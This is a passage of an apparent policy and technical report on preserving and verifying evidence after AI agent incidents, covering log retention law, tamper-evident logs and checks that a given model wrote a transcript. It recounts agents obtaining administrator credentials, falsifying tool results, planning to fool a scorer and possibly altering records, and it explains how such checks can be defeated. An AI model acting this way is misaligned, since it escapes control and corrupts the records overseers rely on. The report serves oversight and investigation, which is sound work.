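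Six months seems about right for keeping the compressed tier of logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept customers' data for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. The false police tip went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, according to the TechRadar article. A 30-day log would have expired in all three cases. These figures may also understate how long discovery can take, since they leave out incidents that haven't been discovered yet.

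### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act has logging rules, but they do not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. Both duties cover only the logs under the company's control.

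These rules were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The rules would leave large gaps even then. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 lists the purposes logs must serve, such as spotting risks, but not what they must contain. A company could perhaps comply without keeping a seed, a chain of thought or a refused tool call. A general coding agent is usually not high-risk, and the Act exempts most research,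 testing and development before a product goes on the market. The July test would probably have fallen under that exemption.

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which in 2025 had reached the stage where national bodies vote on a draft. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common file format for messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events, with digital signatures. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless someone renews it, and this version was due to expire on 29 August. A shared format would have made it easier to line up OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's.

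The United States has only voluntary guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance covers development, evaluation and use, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, so it includes the internal runs that the EU's rules mostly omit.

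National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the fifth practice as keeping the weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments, network logs and rejected tool calls, as far as an investigation needs them. Companies should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let them reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. They should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with a model from outside the family under investigation, which METR did not do in July. Another practice tells developers to restrict the ways someone could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. This also matters for the record, because a copy that runs elsewhere leaves no inference log with the developer.

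This covers most of the minimum record but is less precise about how long to keep it. A company can match the amount of evidence it keeps to the needs of an investigation only once it knows there is something to investigate. The police tip and the Australian breach came to light months later, so the logs had to have been kept for other reasons.

The definition of an incident is also hard to apply. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that get around its operator's limits. An act caused by a planted instruction counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. To classify the login at the courier's portal, the shop would have to establish whether an email had prompted it, which would require the same records that the practices call for keeping. A company should therefore preserve everything until it knows which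 kind of case it has.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update its log-management guide to cover forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle. Mondaq notes that the guide has had no meaningful update in two decades.

GovAI wants legal duties instead. Its September brief recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve, require more reliable attribution of agents, and extend incident reporting to training, evaluation and internal use. It also suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. The first two recommendations depend on each other. Without a rule on preserving data, a company required to attribute its agents' acts could honestly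 say that it had tried and failed because the logs had expired.

### Privacy and the danger of a large store

A complete record of an agent's work contains a lot of other people's information. The shop's agent searched a mailbox to find one password, so its transcript might include customers' addresses, a complaint about a colleague and somebody's sick note. Data protection law generally requires companies to collect no more personal information than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it, which is hard to reconcile with a rule to keep everything for six months.

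The privacy objection is weakest for tests and training runs, because most of the text comes from the developer and no customer has asked for privacy there. Legislators could require full records of these runs first, although the records would still include some outside data, such as the non-public files that OpenAI's agent reached in Australia.

For customers' data, the developer could encrypt old logs and split the key into shares. The developer, a court and the investigating body could each hold one, for example, with any two shares enough to rebuild the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the key is 7, the shares can be points on a line that starts at 7 and rises by a secret random amount, say 5, at each step. The points at steps one, two and three are then 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them determine the line and therefore its starting value, which is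 the key. One point is not enough, because countless lines pass through it. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

With this arrangement, the investigator and the court could together open the logs even if the developer refused, but none of the three could read them alone. Destroying the shares after six months would also make any forgotten backups unreadable. But the developer sees the text while the model is running and could keep a second copy, so the method mainly protects against thieves and curious staff. The logs also can't be searched quickly, which is a reason to exclude the most recent weeks from the arrangement.

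Another option is to keep only a fingerprint of some content, a short code computed from it that changes if the content does. If the shop's agent reads a contract, the log could store the contract's fingerprint, and an investigator could later check it against the original, supplied by the shop. This works for files that someone else will certainly keep, but not for web pages and incoming email, which are the most likely places for a planted instruction and can disappear before anyone asks for them. Short, predictable data can also be recovered from its fingerprint. A fast computer can identify a ten-digit phone number in seconds by trying every possible number, unless the developer mixes a secret value into each fingerprint.

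Incidents are hardest to investigate when the customer has an agreement under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases, though strict criteria for granting such agreements could reduce misuse. A better agreement might let a hospital, for example, keep the full transcript on its own systems under its own privacy rules, while the developer keeps the time, the account, the checkpoint and a fingerprint of the transcript. Investigators could then use the fingerprint to detect whether the transcript had been replaced, although the hospital could still lose or delete its copy.

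A large store of transcripts is also a target for spies, criminals and agents. Working passwords in a log would have been as useful to the agents that broke into OpenAI on 19 July as the keys they found. The list of credentials should therefore identify each one without containing the secret. The log will still contain the password in the email that the shop's agent read, because the investigator needs the full email. It is safer to give agents their own short-lived credentials, as the TechRadar article recommends, and to change any other password an agent has read, so that the ones in the log no longer work.

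## How tamper-evident logs work and what they prove

A developer can keep every record an investigator needs and still change some before handing them over. METR had to take OpenAI's word that the July transcripts were unaltered, and a tamper-evident log would have let it check. Such a log lets an outsider detect changes to a record, though it doesn't prevent them. The main techniques are decades old, and in 2026 several research groups applied them to AI agents.

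### Hashes and hash chains

All of these techniques use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data, from a single word to a full hard drive, into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. The fingerprint begins with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Computing a fingerprint takes almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

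Separate fingerprints for each entry would not reveal that somebody had removed an entry together with its fingerprint, so the fingerprints have to be linked. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta did this in 1991 to prove when a document existed, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs. In their hash chain, each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

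h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the fingerprint after that entry. Suppose the furniture shop's agent log has four entries: the agent opens the courier's tracking page, searches the email, finds the password, and logs in to the portal. If somebody alters the entry for the email search, h(2), h(3) and h(4) all change.

The chain alone does not stop the shop from rewriting the second entry and recomputing the hashes from there on, which would take only a moment. The new chain would be as consistent as the old one. But if the courier had received h(4) on the day of the login, the rewritten chain would not match it.

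In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed the risk that an intruder later takes over the logging machine. In designs of this kind, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who breaks in at noon and finds the current key can't forge the morning's entries. A trusted party keeps the first key elsewhere and can derive all the later keys from it to check the log. For an AI company, this protects the log from intruders and the company's own agents, but not from the company itself if it also keeps the first key.

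### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking a chain is slow because, to confirm that one entry belongs to it, an investigator needs at least a fingerprint of every later entry. For a chain of 1.2 million entries, that means 600,000 fingerprints on average, or about 19 MB.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. The software takes a fingerprint of each entry, hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. If the shop's four entries have the fingerprints a, b, c and d, the calculation is:

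ab = H(a, b)
cd = H(c, d)
root = H(ab, cd)

The shop can prove that the third entry, the discovery of the password, is in the log by giving the investigator that entry and the hashes d and ab. The investigator computes c from the entry, then cd from c and d, and then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches a root the investigator already holds, the entry was in the log when the shop computed that root. The investigator doesn't need to see the other three entries, which may contain customers' emails.

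Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. The July message board had about 1.2 million entries, which fit in a tree with 21 levels of pairing (20 levels hold only about 1.05 million). A proof therefore takes at most 21 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), tested a log of 80 million events and could prove that it contained any one of them with about 3 KB of data, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

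An investigator can use the same tree to check that a longer log still contains an earlier, shorter one. Suppose the shop's log had only three entries on Monday, with the root H(ab, c), and gained the fourth on Tuesday. The shop supplies ab, c and d. The investigator computes Monday's root from ab and c, and Tuesday's root from all three. If both match the roots the shop reported on those days, Monday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the shop had edited one of them on Monday night, it could not supply fingerprints that produce both roots.

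### Witnesses

The owner of a log can change it without being detected if nobody else has a copy of the root. The owner therefore signs each new root together with the time and the number of entries, and sends this "signed tree head" to outside witnesses, such as a standards agency, a university or a foreign AI safety institute. The owner can't later deny having reported a root it signed. A witness needs almost no storage and never sees the log's contents, so trade secrets are a poor reason for the owner to refuse to send tree heads.

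Certificate Transparency already works like this on the web. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and a company that secretly issued a false one could help someone impersonate a bank. Public logs now record certificates in Merkle trees, so the bank can look for any issued in its name that it did not request. *Right to History* (2026) notes that these logs protect billions of certificates and applies the same design to the actions of AI agents.

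A dishonest owner could still keep two logs and show one to the witness and the other to the investigator. To prevent this, Crosby and Wallach propose that witnesses compare the fingerprints they have received, or that the owner publish them where everyone sees the same ones, such as in a newspaper. They also stress that somebody has to check the fingerprints, because an owner who knows that nobody will ever examine a particular one can alter the entries it covers without being caught. A law that required developers to lodge fingerprints would therefore also need to make someone responsible for auditing them.

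Some of the 2026 proposals use a blockchain as the witness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each action an agent takes. Publishing one root for every 100 actions costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions, so a log as long as the July message board would cost about $28. The paper sees the main use in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. It says that if they have agreed on one, a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. Most AI investigations would probably have a neutral party, since a legislature could name the witnesses.

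Append-only storage alone does not remove the need to trust the developer that runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log inside the operator's own systems "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

These logs can be compatible with rules on deleting personal data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls, the chain covers fingerprints of the content rather than the content itself, so the operator can erase old customer data, add an entry recording the erasure, and still verify the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each action with its own key, so that a company could disclose three actions out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Limiting disclosure this way only works if the company cooperates, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every action in it.

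Their prototype also has a serious gap for anyone investigating motive, because it deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. They argue that reasoning traces differ between models, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging them. A developer could address most of these problems by encrypting the reasoning, storing it outside the log, and putting only its fingerprint in the log.

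### What fingerprints would have fixed in July

Agents had administrator rights by 19 July, so METR could not rule out that they had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it the next day. Suppose instead that the server had added every new entry to a Merkle tree, and OpenAI had given a witness a signed tree head at the end of 13 July.

By METR's counts, about 1.12 million of the 1.2 million entries date from 7 to 13 July, so this one head would have covered roughly 93% of the board. METR could have rebuilt the tree from OpenAI's copy within minutes. If the roots had matched, METR would have known that nobody had changed any of those entries after 13 July, whatever rights the agents had gained by the 19th. If they had not matched, METR would have known that something was wrong but not what. To find the altered entries, it would also have needed the fingerprints of all the entries,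 about 38 MB of data, which it could have checked against the lodged root. The fingerprints would not have let METR recover deleted messages.

Nobody would have chosen in advance to protect only the message board, so the tree would have had to cover everything on that part of the server. OpenAI's copy contained about 20 million files and directories, most of which were not messages. A proof for one entry would have required 25 fingerprints, or 800 bytes in total.

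A head lodged on 13 July would have been a little late, though, because METR found that agents had obtained administrator credentials for the package server by that day. METR is not sure how they used them, if at all. The head would have matched the board as it stood that evening, including any changes the agents had made by then. Hourly heads from 8 July would have been much better, because an agent could then have changed a message undetected only until the next head was lodged.

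The head would not have covered the about 82,000 entries that came after 13 July, or what agents wrote elsewhere. They had started another board on the same server five hours earlier, and they also shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on that server.

OpenAI lost messages when it replaced the server on 6 July. A log head from June could not have recovered them, but if the company still has the old server's storage, the head would let an investigator confirm years later that the storage was intact.

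### Integrity, truth and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. It is true if its entries were correct at the time, and complete if every relevant event has an entry. A tamper-evident log can establish integrity, but not truth or completeness. For example, it would have preserved the tool results that agents falsified in July in the same way as the genuine ones.

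Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to aider, a program that connects a model to coding tools, and made the program write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because it had sealed exactly what the program gave it.

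Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used program of the same kind, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of one set of 28 runs. An investigator reading those records would have seen an orderly sequence of actions and no sign of what the model had first tried to do. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder partly on SWE-agent records and detected every edit and deletion, but they state that completeness is not one of their goals, and their method could not have revealed a reply that was never recorded.

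Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't reveal actions that an agent leaves out of its log. An agent that sends two approved emails and logs both produces the same log, with the same signatures, chains and lodged fingerprints, as one that also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. An investigator can tell which happened only from a record that somebody else wrote.

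Some findings need much more evidence than others. An investigator can show that an agent sent one forbidden email with a reliable record of that email and a complete list of approvals that does not include it. Showing that the agent never sent one requires records that would have captured every such email. The claim that a model chose an act means that nobody told the model to do it, so it likewise requires records that would have captured any such instruction.

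Crosby and Wallach describe a way to prove a more limited form of completeness. If the software marks certain entries as important when it writes them, each branch of the tree can carry a mark showing whether it contains any. The owner can then hand over the marked entries with a proof that the log contains no other marked entries. If OpenAI's log had marked every entry recording a connection out of the test environment, the company could have proved that it gave METR all of those entries. However, the owner has to choose which kinds of entries to mark when it sets up the log, and the proof covers only what reached the log.

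Reading a record carefully does not replace having a second record to compare it with. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to find it.

| Who or what checked | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
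| Comparison with an outside log, in a separate test | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The researchers chose alterations that were hard to spot, so crude tampering would be easier to find. Still, the results are a reason to give little weight to METR's remark that it noticed no evidence of redaction. METR's transcripts were also far longer than the experiment's, which came from runs of at most seven minutes.

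### Who might alter the record

An outside attacker, the agent and the developer could each have a reason to change a log, but they control different amounts of the logging system. An attacker starts with no control and may gain some. An agent can influence the entries about its own actions without breaking into anything. The developer usually controls the whole system from the start.

| Measure | Outside attacker | Agent | Developer |
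|---|---|---|---|
| A key that changes after each entry | Protects entries from before the break-in | Protects entries from before it gained control | No protection if the developer has the first key |
| Fingerprints lodged with witnesses | Reveal later changes | Reveal later changes | Reveal later changes |
| A recorder outside the agent's reach | Helps if the attacker can't reach it either | Strong for the routes it covers | Little help, since the developer runs it |
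| Sequence numbers and heartbeats | Reveal deletions and stoppages | Reveal deletions and stoppages | Help only if a witness receives them |
| Logs of victims and cloud hosts | Reveal false or missing entries about outside activity | Reveal false or missing entries about outside activity | Reveal false or missing entries about outside activity |
| Hardware attestation | Helps against changes to the logging software | Helps against changes to the logging software | Weaker, since the developer may have the machines |

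None of these measures ensures that a log is accurate once an attacker controls the machine that writes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder can then protect only the entries from before the break-in. An investigator therefore has to establish when the break-in occurred and seek outside evidence for everything the machine recorded afterwards. Lodging heads more often leaves fewer recent entries unprotected.

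The best defence against tampering by an agent is to record its actions somewhere it can't reach. The outside log in Dai and colleagues' test sat between the program and the model, and between the program and the tools. The program had to pass through those two points to do anything, regardless of what it wrote in its own records. None of the 16 agent programs whose code they reviewed keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program. *aiAuthZ* puts the log on a separate machine, along with the keys and the rules on what the agent may do.

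Each entry in that log also has a sequence number, so deleting entry 4,012 leaves a visible jump from 4,011 to 4,013. Numbers assigned outside the agents' containers could have shown where each gap in METR's transcripts was and how many entries were missing, but they can't reveal an action that never received a number.

Sequence numbers also can't show that someone has cut off the end of a log, because no later number follows the missing entries. To make this detectable, the recorder can include a signed head of the log in its heartbeat, the regular signal that it is still running, and send it to a witness. The witness then knows when the log stopped, but not why.

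A recorder that the agent can't reach does little to stop the company that owns the recorder from tampering with the log. Having a separate team run the recorder may catch an employee acting alone, but the company's management could still direct both teams. The developer's inference log can serve as an independent check on a customer's records, but when the developer is running an internal test, the only independent logs are those of outsiders such as the victim, the cloud host and the network provider.

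For July, that means comparing OpenAI's transcripts with Hugging Face's log, which covers 9 to 13 July according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Each record has to be checked against the other, because a command found only in Hugging Face's log may mean the transcripts are incomplete, and one found only in a transcript may never have run. METR made one small comparison of this kind and found that the transcripts show agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems on the day Hugging Face says it shut them out.

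A mismatch does not prove that anyone tampered with the records. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company's agent log passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails, but the company's mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record shows who sent the email. METR's transcripts had gaps, so some of Hugging Face's entries would probably have had no match even if everyone was honest.

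Outside logs also cover only part of an incident. Hugging Face could record the commands that reached it, but not the days agents spent on OpenAI's own server discussing how to fool the scorer. A network provider can usually tell when a connection took place and how much data it carried, but not what an encrypted message said. The victim may have something to hide too, such as a warning it ignored, so it should also lodge fingerprints of its logs.

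Hardware attestation is meant to make the developer's own machines more trustworthy. Some processors contain a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, and use it to sign a fingerprint of the software they load. An outsider can check the signature. If the fingerprint matches logging software that an investigator has already reviewed, that is good evidence that the machine was running that software and not an altered version. *Right to History* describes a related design, attested append-only memory, in which a small trusted component can add entries to a log but can't change old ones.

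Crosby and Wallach point out that such systems depend on protecting the hardware from someone with complete physical access. A developer that owns its data centre has that access, and security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processors of this type in the lab. The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer and read the software carefully, because attestation identifies a program without showing that it works properly. For example, SWE-agent would have dropped the same replies on attested hardware. Attestation is more convincing when the machines belong to a separate cloud host, because the developer then can't open them, though the cloud host still can.

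## What access to model weights adds

A tamper-evident log can prove that a transcript labelled GPT-5.6 Sol has not changed since July, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it. METR's estimate that the unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack depends on OpenAI's labels. An investigator with the weights could test those labels and check whether the model a developer hands over after an incident is the one that ran during it. Neither check would explain why a model acted as it did.

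### Scoring a transcript against a model

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To test whether a candidate model wrote a transcript, an investigator feeds the model the recorded input and output, and notes the probability it gives to each output token. Because the model doesn't have to generate the output, it can process many tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed at three to five times that of generating text.

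One model's probabilities mean little on their own, because any particular long sentence is improbable. Investigators therefore compare candidates. Suppose the sofa agent's reasoning contains two tokens to which candidate A gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and candidate B gives 0.50 and 0.33. Multiplying them gives 0.18 for A and 0.165 for B, so these two tokens are about 1.09 times as likely under A. For a long text the products become tiny, and it is easier to add logarithms:

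L = Σ [ln pA(t) − ln pB(t)]

Here pA(t) and pB(t) are the probabilities that A and B give to output token t, given everything before it, and the sum covers all the output tokens. L is the log-likelihood ratio. The text is e^L times as likely under A as under B, so a positive L means it is more likely under A.

If A wrote the text, the average contribution per token to L will be close to the divergence of B from A, measured in nats. A divergence of 0.01 nats is small, about the difference between giving two words equal chances and giving them 57% and 43%. But over 1,000 tokens it adds up to an expected L of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, such a text would typically be about 22,000 times as likely under A as under B.

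L varies around that figure from text to text. If every token were a two-word choice like the one above, L would usually fall between 5.5 and 14.5, or ratios from about 250 to 2 million. In a little over 1% of texts, L would favour the wrong model.

Longer texts also give much stronger evidence, although tokens that both models predict with near certainty, such as the rest of a web address the agent is copying, add almost nothing. The sofa agent may have written only 300 tokens, which would give an expected ratio of 20 to 1. The July agents wrote so much that a single transcript would probably have been enough to distinguish the research model from GPT-5.6 Sol. Two checkpoints saved a day apart in training would be much harder to tell apart. If they differ by 0.0001 nats per token, investigators would need 100,000 tokens to reach the same expected ratio of 22,000 to 1.

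For this calculation, investigators need the sampling settings, the number format and the exact input, including the system prompt. A transcript of several million tokens is probably longer than the model can process at once, so they also need a record of what the scaffolding cut or summarised. They can score only the tokens that the model generated. Tool results count as input, so scoring would not directly test the ones that agents falsified in July.

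Scoring can sometimes reveal signs that someone changed the input. Suppose the furniture shop deleted "use any means you like" from the employee's request before handing over the transcript. If the agent later wrote "I'm allowed to use any means", that sentence would be unexpectedly improbable given the remaining text. This would not prove that anyone had edited the request, but it would help investigators decide what to check.

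The test only ranks the candidates that investigators have. If a third model wrote the text, A or B will still rank first, possibly by a huge factor. Investigators can partly guard against this by checking whether the text is typical of the top-ranked model. They calculate the text's cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over its tokens, and compare it with the average for texts that the model certainly wrote. If the text's cross-entropy is much higher, the right model is probably missing from the list.

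A dishonest developer could defeat that check. Karvonen and colleagues took a compressed version of the model Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance.

METR could have tried half of the comparison without the research model. OpenAI labeled 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last batch as GPT-5.6 Sol's and the other 1,074 as the research model's. With an interface that returned Sol's probabilities for text they supplied, METR's investigators could have checked whether the 122 looked typical of Sol and the others did not. Hugging Face could not have done this from its own log, which contained the agents' commands but not the preceding prompts and reasoning.

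### Why a rerun rarely matches

An alternative is to give the model the same input and see whether it writes the same output. Even with the right seed, the output may differ, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

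Chips that run language models keep more digits but have the same problem. The order of the additions varies with the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling in the same batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, other people's requests can also affect which part a token goes through. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through Qwen3-235B, always taking the most likely word, produced 80 different replies.

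Developers can remove much of this variation with software whose results do not depend on the batch. An investigator can then rerun the model once and look for an exact match, as long as the model, software and device are the same. Such deterministic inference would be ideal for investigations, but the developer has to be using it when the incident happens. Many companies also run one model on several types of chip, which would reintroduce the variation.

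Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences. It relies on how most software picks a token, by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. In the earlier example, "tell the employee" had a score of 2 and "search the email" a score of 1. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces noise of 0.2 and 1.5. The totals are 2.2 and 2.5, so the agent searches the email. An investigator with the same seed gets the same noise. Even if rounding changes the scores to 1.98 and 1.01, the second option still has the higher total. If the transcript showed the agent telling the employee instead, the investigator would record a gap of 0.33 between the two totals. Many gaps like that across a text suggest that another model wrote it, or the same model with other settings.

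With the right model and seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per number changes the model slightly. With 300 output tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished the compressed model from the original with an accuracy above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The developer only has to record the seed, and the checker has to run the model over the text once. Adjusting the temperature defeated the cross-entropy detectors but not Token-DiFR.

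The test was less accurate when the developer and the checker used different chips. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on different chips, but it could with a few thousand tokens on matching equipment. This is a practical reason to run the check on the developer's own machines. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and no experiment compared successive checkpoints of one model, so it is hard to say how well the method would have worked on OpenAI's research family.

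Other methods compare the model's activations and need far less text. A developer can store a compressed fingerprint of the activations during the run, and an investigator can later recompute it from the weights and the text. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, the fingerprint needed 7.25 bytes per token, about twice as much as the text itself.

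*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the largest activations in the model's last layer as a fingerprint, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Its abstract reports 100% accuracy in detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single cut-off for all models missed compressed weights. When they trained a separate detector on TOPLOC's fingerprints, it detected 4-bit compression from relatively few tokens, so the weakness seems to be the cut-off.

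Activation fingerprints show that a model processed a text, but not that it wrote it. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a company could invent a text, run the real model over it and store valid fingerprints. The seed check is harder to defeat, provided the developer recorded the seed when the text was generated. Someone choosing a seed afterwards could try many until one fits a short forged passage.

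Even the seed check can't detect a forgery made with the genuine model. A developer could delete an embarrassing instruction, run the same checkpoint again on the edited prompt and file the result as the original transcript. The forgery would pass every test above, because the model did write it. To rule this out, investigators need a fingerprint of the original transcript, and a witness must have received that fingerprint before the developer had a reason to forge the transcript.

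### Proofs that do not require the weights

All of these methods require the checker to have the weights and the full text, which is more than most developers want to share. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

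On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that is considerably faster. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights and can then attach a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof, which fails if the reply came from other weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

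| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the fingerprint | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, or 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary processing |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on ordinary processors |

The accuracy is based on a mathematical proof, which the team checked with Lean, a proof-checking program, so there is no error rate to report. The proof covers the protocol and a slow reference checker, but not the fast checker that people would normally use.

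FlashProve could not have helped with the July transcripts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only for mixture-of-experts models, and proves the output of a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling. A developer also can't apply it afterwards to replies from its normal software. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 such replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position.

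Proving every reply would also take too much computing power. The 30,000 agents in the earlier storage estimate write 1.5 million tokens a second, and proving that output alone would take about 13,600 H100s running continuously. A developer could instead prove a random sample of replies, which might be enough to catch routine substitution of a cheaper model. But investigators usually care about a few particular actions, and those are unlikely to be in the sample.

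*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for unmodified models with random sampling, checking only randomly chosen parts of the computation. On a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took about 103 times as long as producing the reply. At the default settings, a company could also falsify just under half of the computation or the words in every reply and still pass. Song left this gap deliberately because the system is designed to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, but the gap would be unacceptable in an investigation that depends on one sentence.

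Some proof systems do not keep the weights secret. *Sable* (2026) describes one whose proofs gradually reveal the weights, so about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. The system is intended for auditing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

For now, proofs of this kind would be most useful before an incident. According to a summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running, and auditors could use such a proof to confirm that a company is serving the model they tested. If an incident followed, investigators would at least know which model customers had been using.

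### Fingerprinting the weights at each deployment

Hashing the weights solves much of the identity problem with less effort. Whenever a developer loads a model onto its servers, its software can compute a hash of the weight files and record it in the log next to the job number. If the developer deposits that entry with a witness, investigators can later hash the files they receive to check whether they match. Hashing a 2 TB checkpoint at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, and splitting the files among several machines makes it faster.

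The software has to hash the files used to run the model. Developers often compress a model before serving it, which changes the hash. If OpenAI had filed only the hash of a master copy, the compressed version on its servers would have looked like an unrelated model. The log should also list any add-on files that modify the weights, the software that loads them, and the program that splits text into tokens.

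A matching hash shows that the developer has handed over the model it logged, but not that this model wrote a particular transcript. With only the hash, investigators would have to rely on the label at the top of the transcript for that, and the log could name the wrong job. Scoring the transcript with the model tests whether the model wrote it. Investigators still need the hash, because without it a developer could supply a slightly different checkpoint that scores almost as well.

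Lodged fingerprints would also help investigators check that the candidate list is complete. An investigator relying on OpenAI's own list in late July would have missed the checkpoint that the company overlooked until the 29th. A log of every deployment would have included it, unless someone had loaded the model outside the logging system.

### Four kinds of access

Investigators can get access to a model in several ways, which differ in what they allow and what could go wrong.

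| Access | What investigators can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Query interface | Send prompts and read replies. They can score transcripts only if the interface returns probabilities for text they supply | The developer could put a different model behind the interface |
| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Hash the weights, score transcripts and repeat runs on the original equipment | The developer controls the building and usually the machines |
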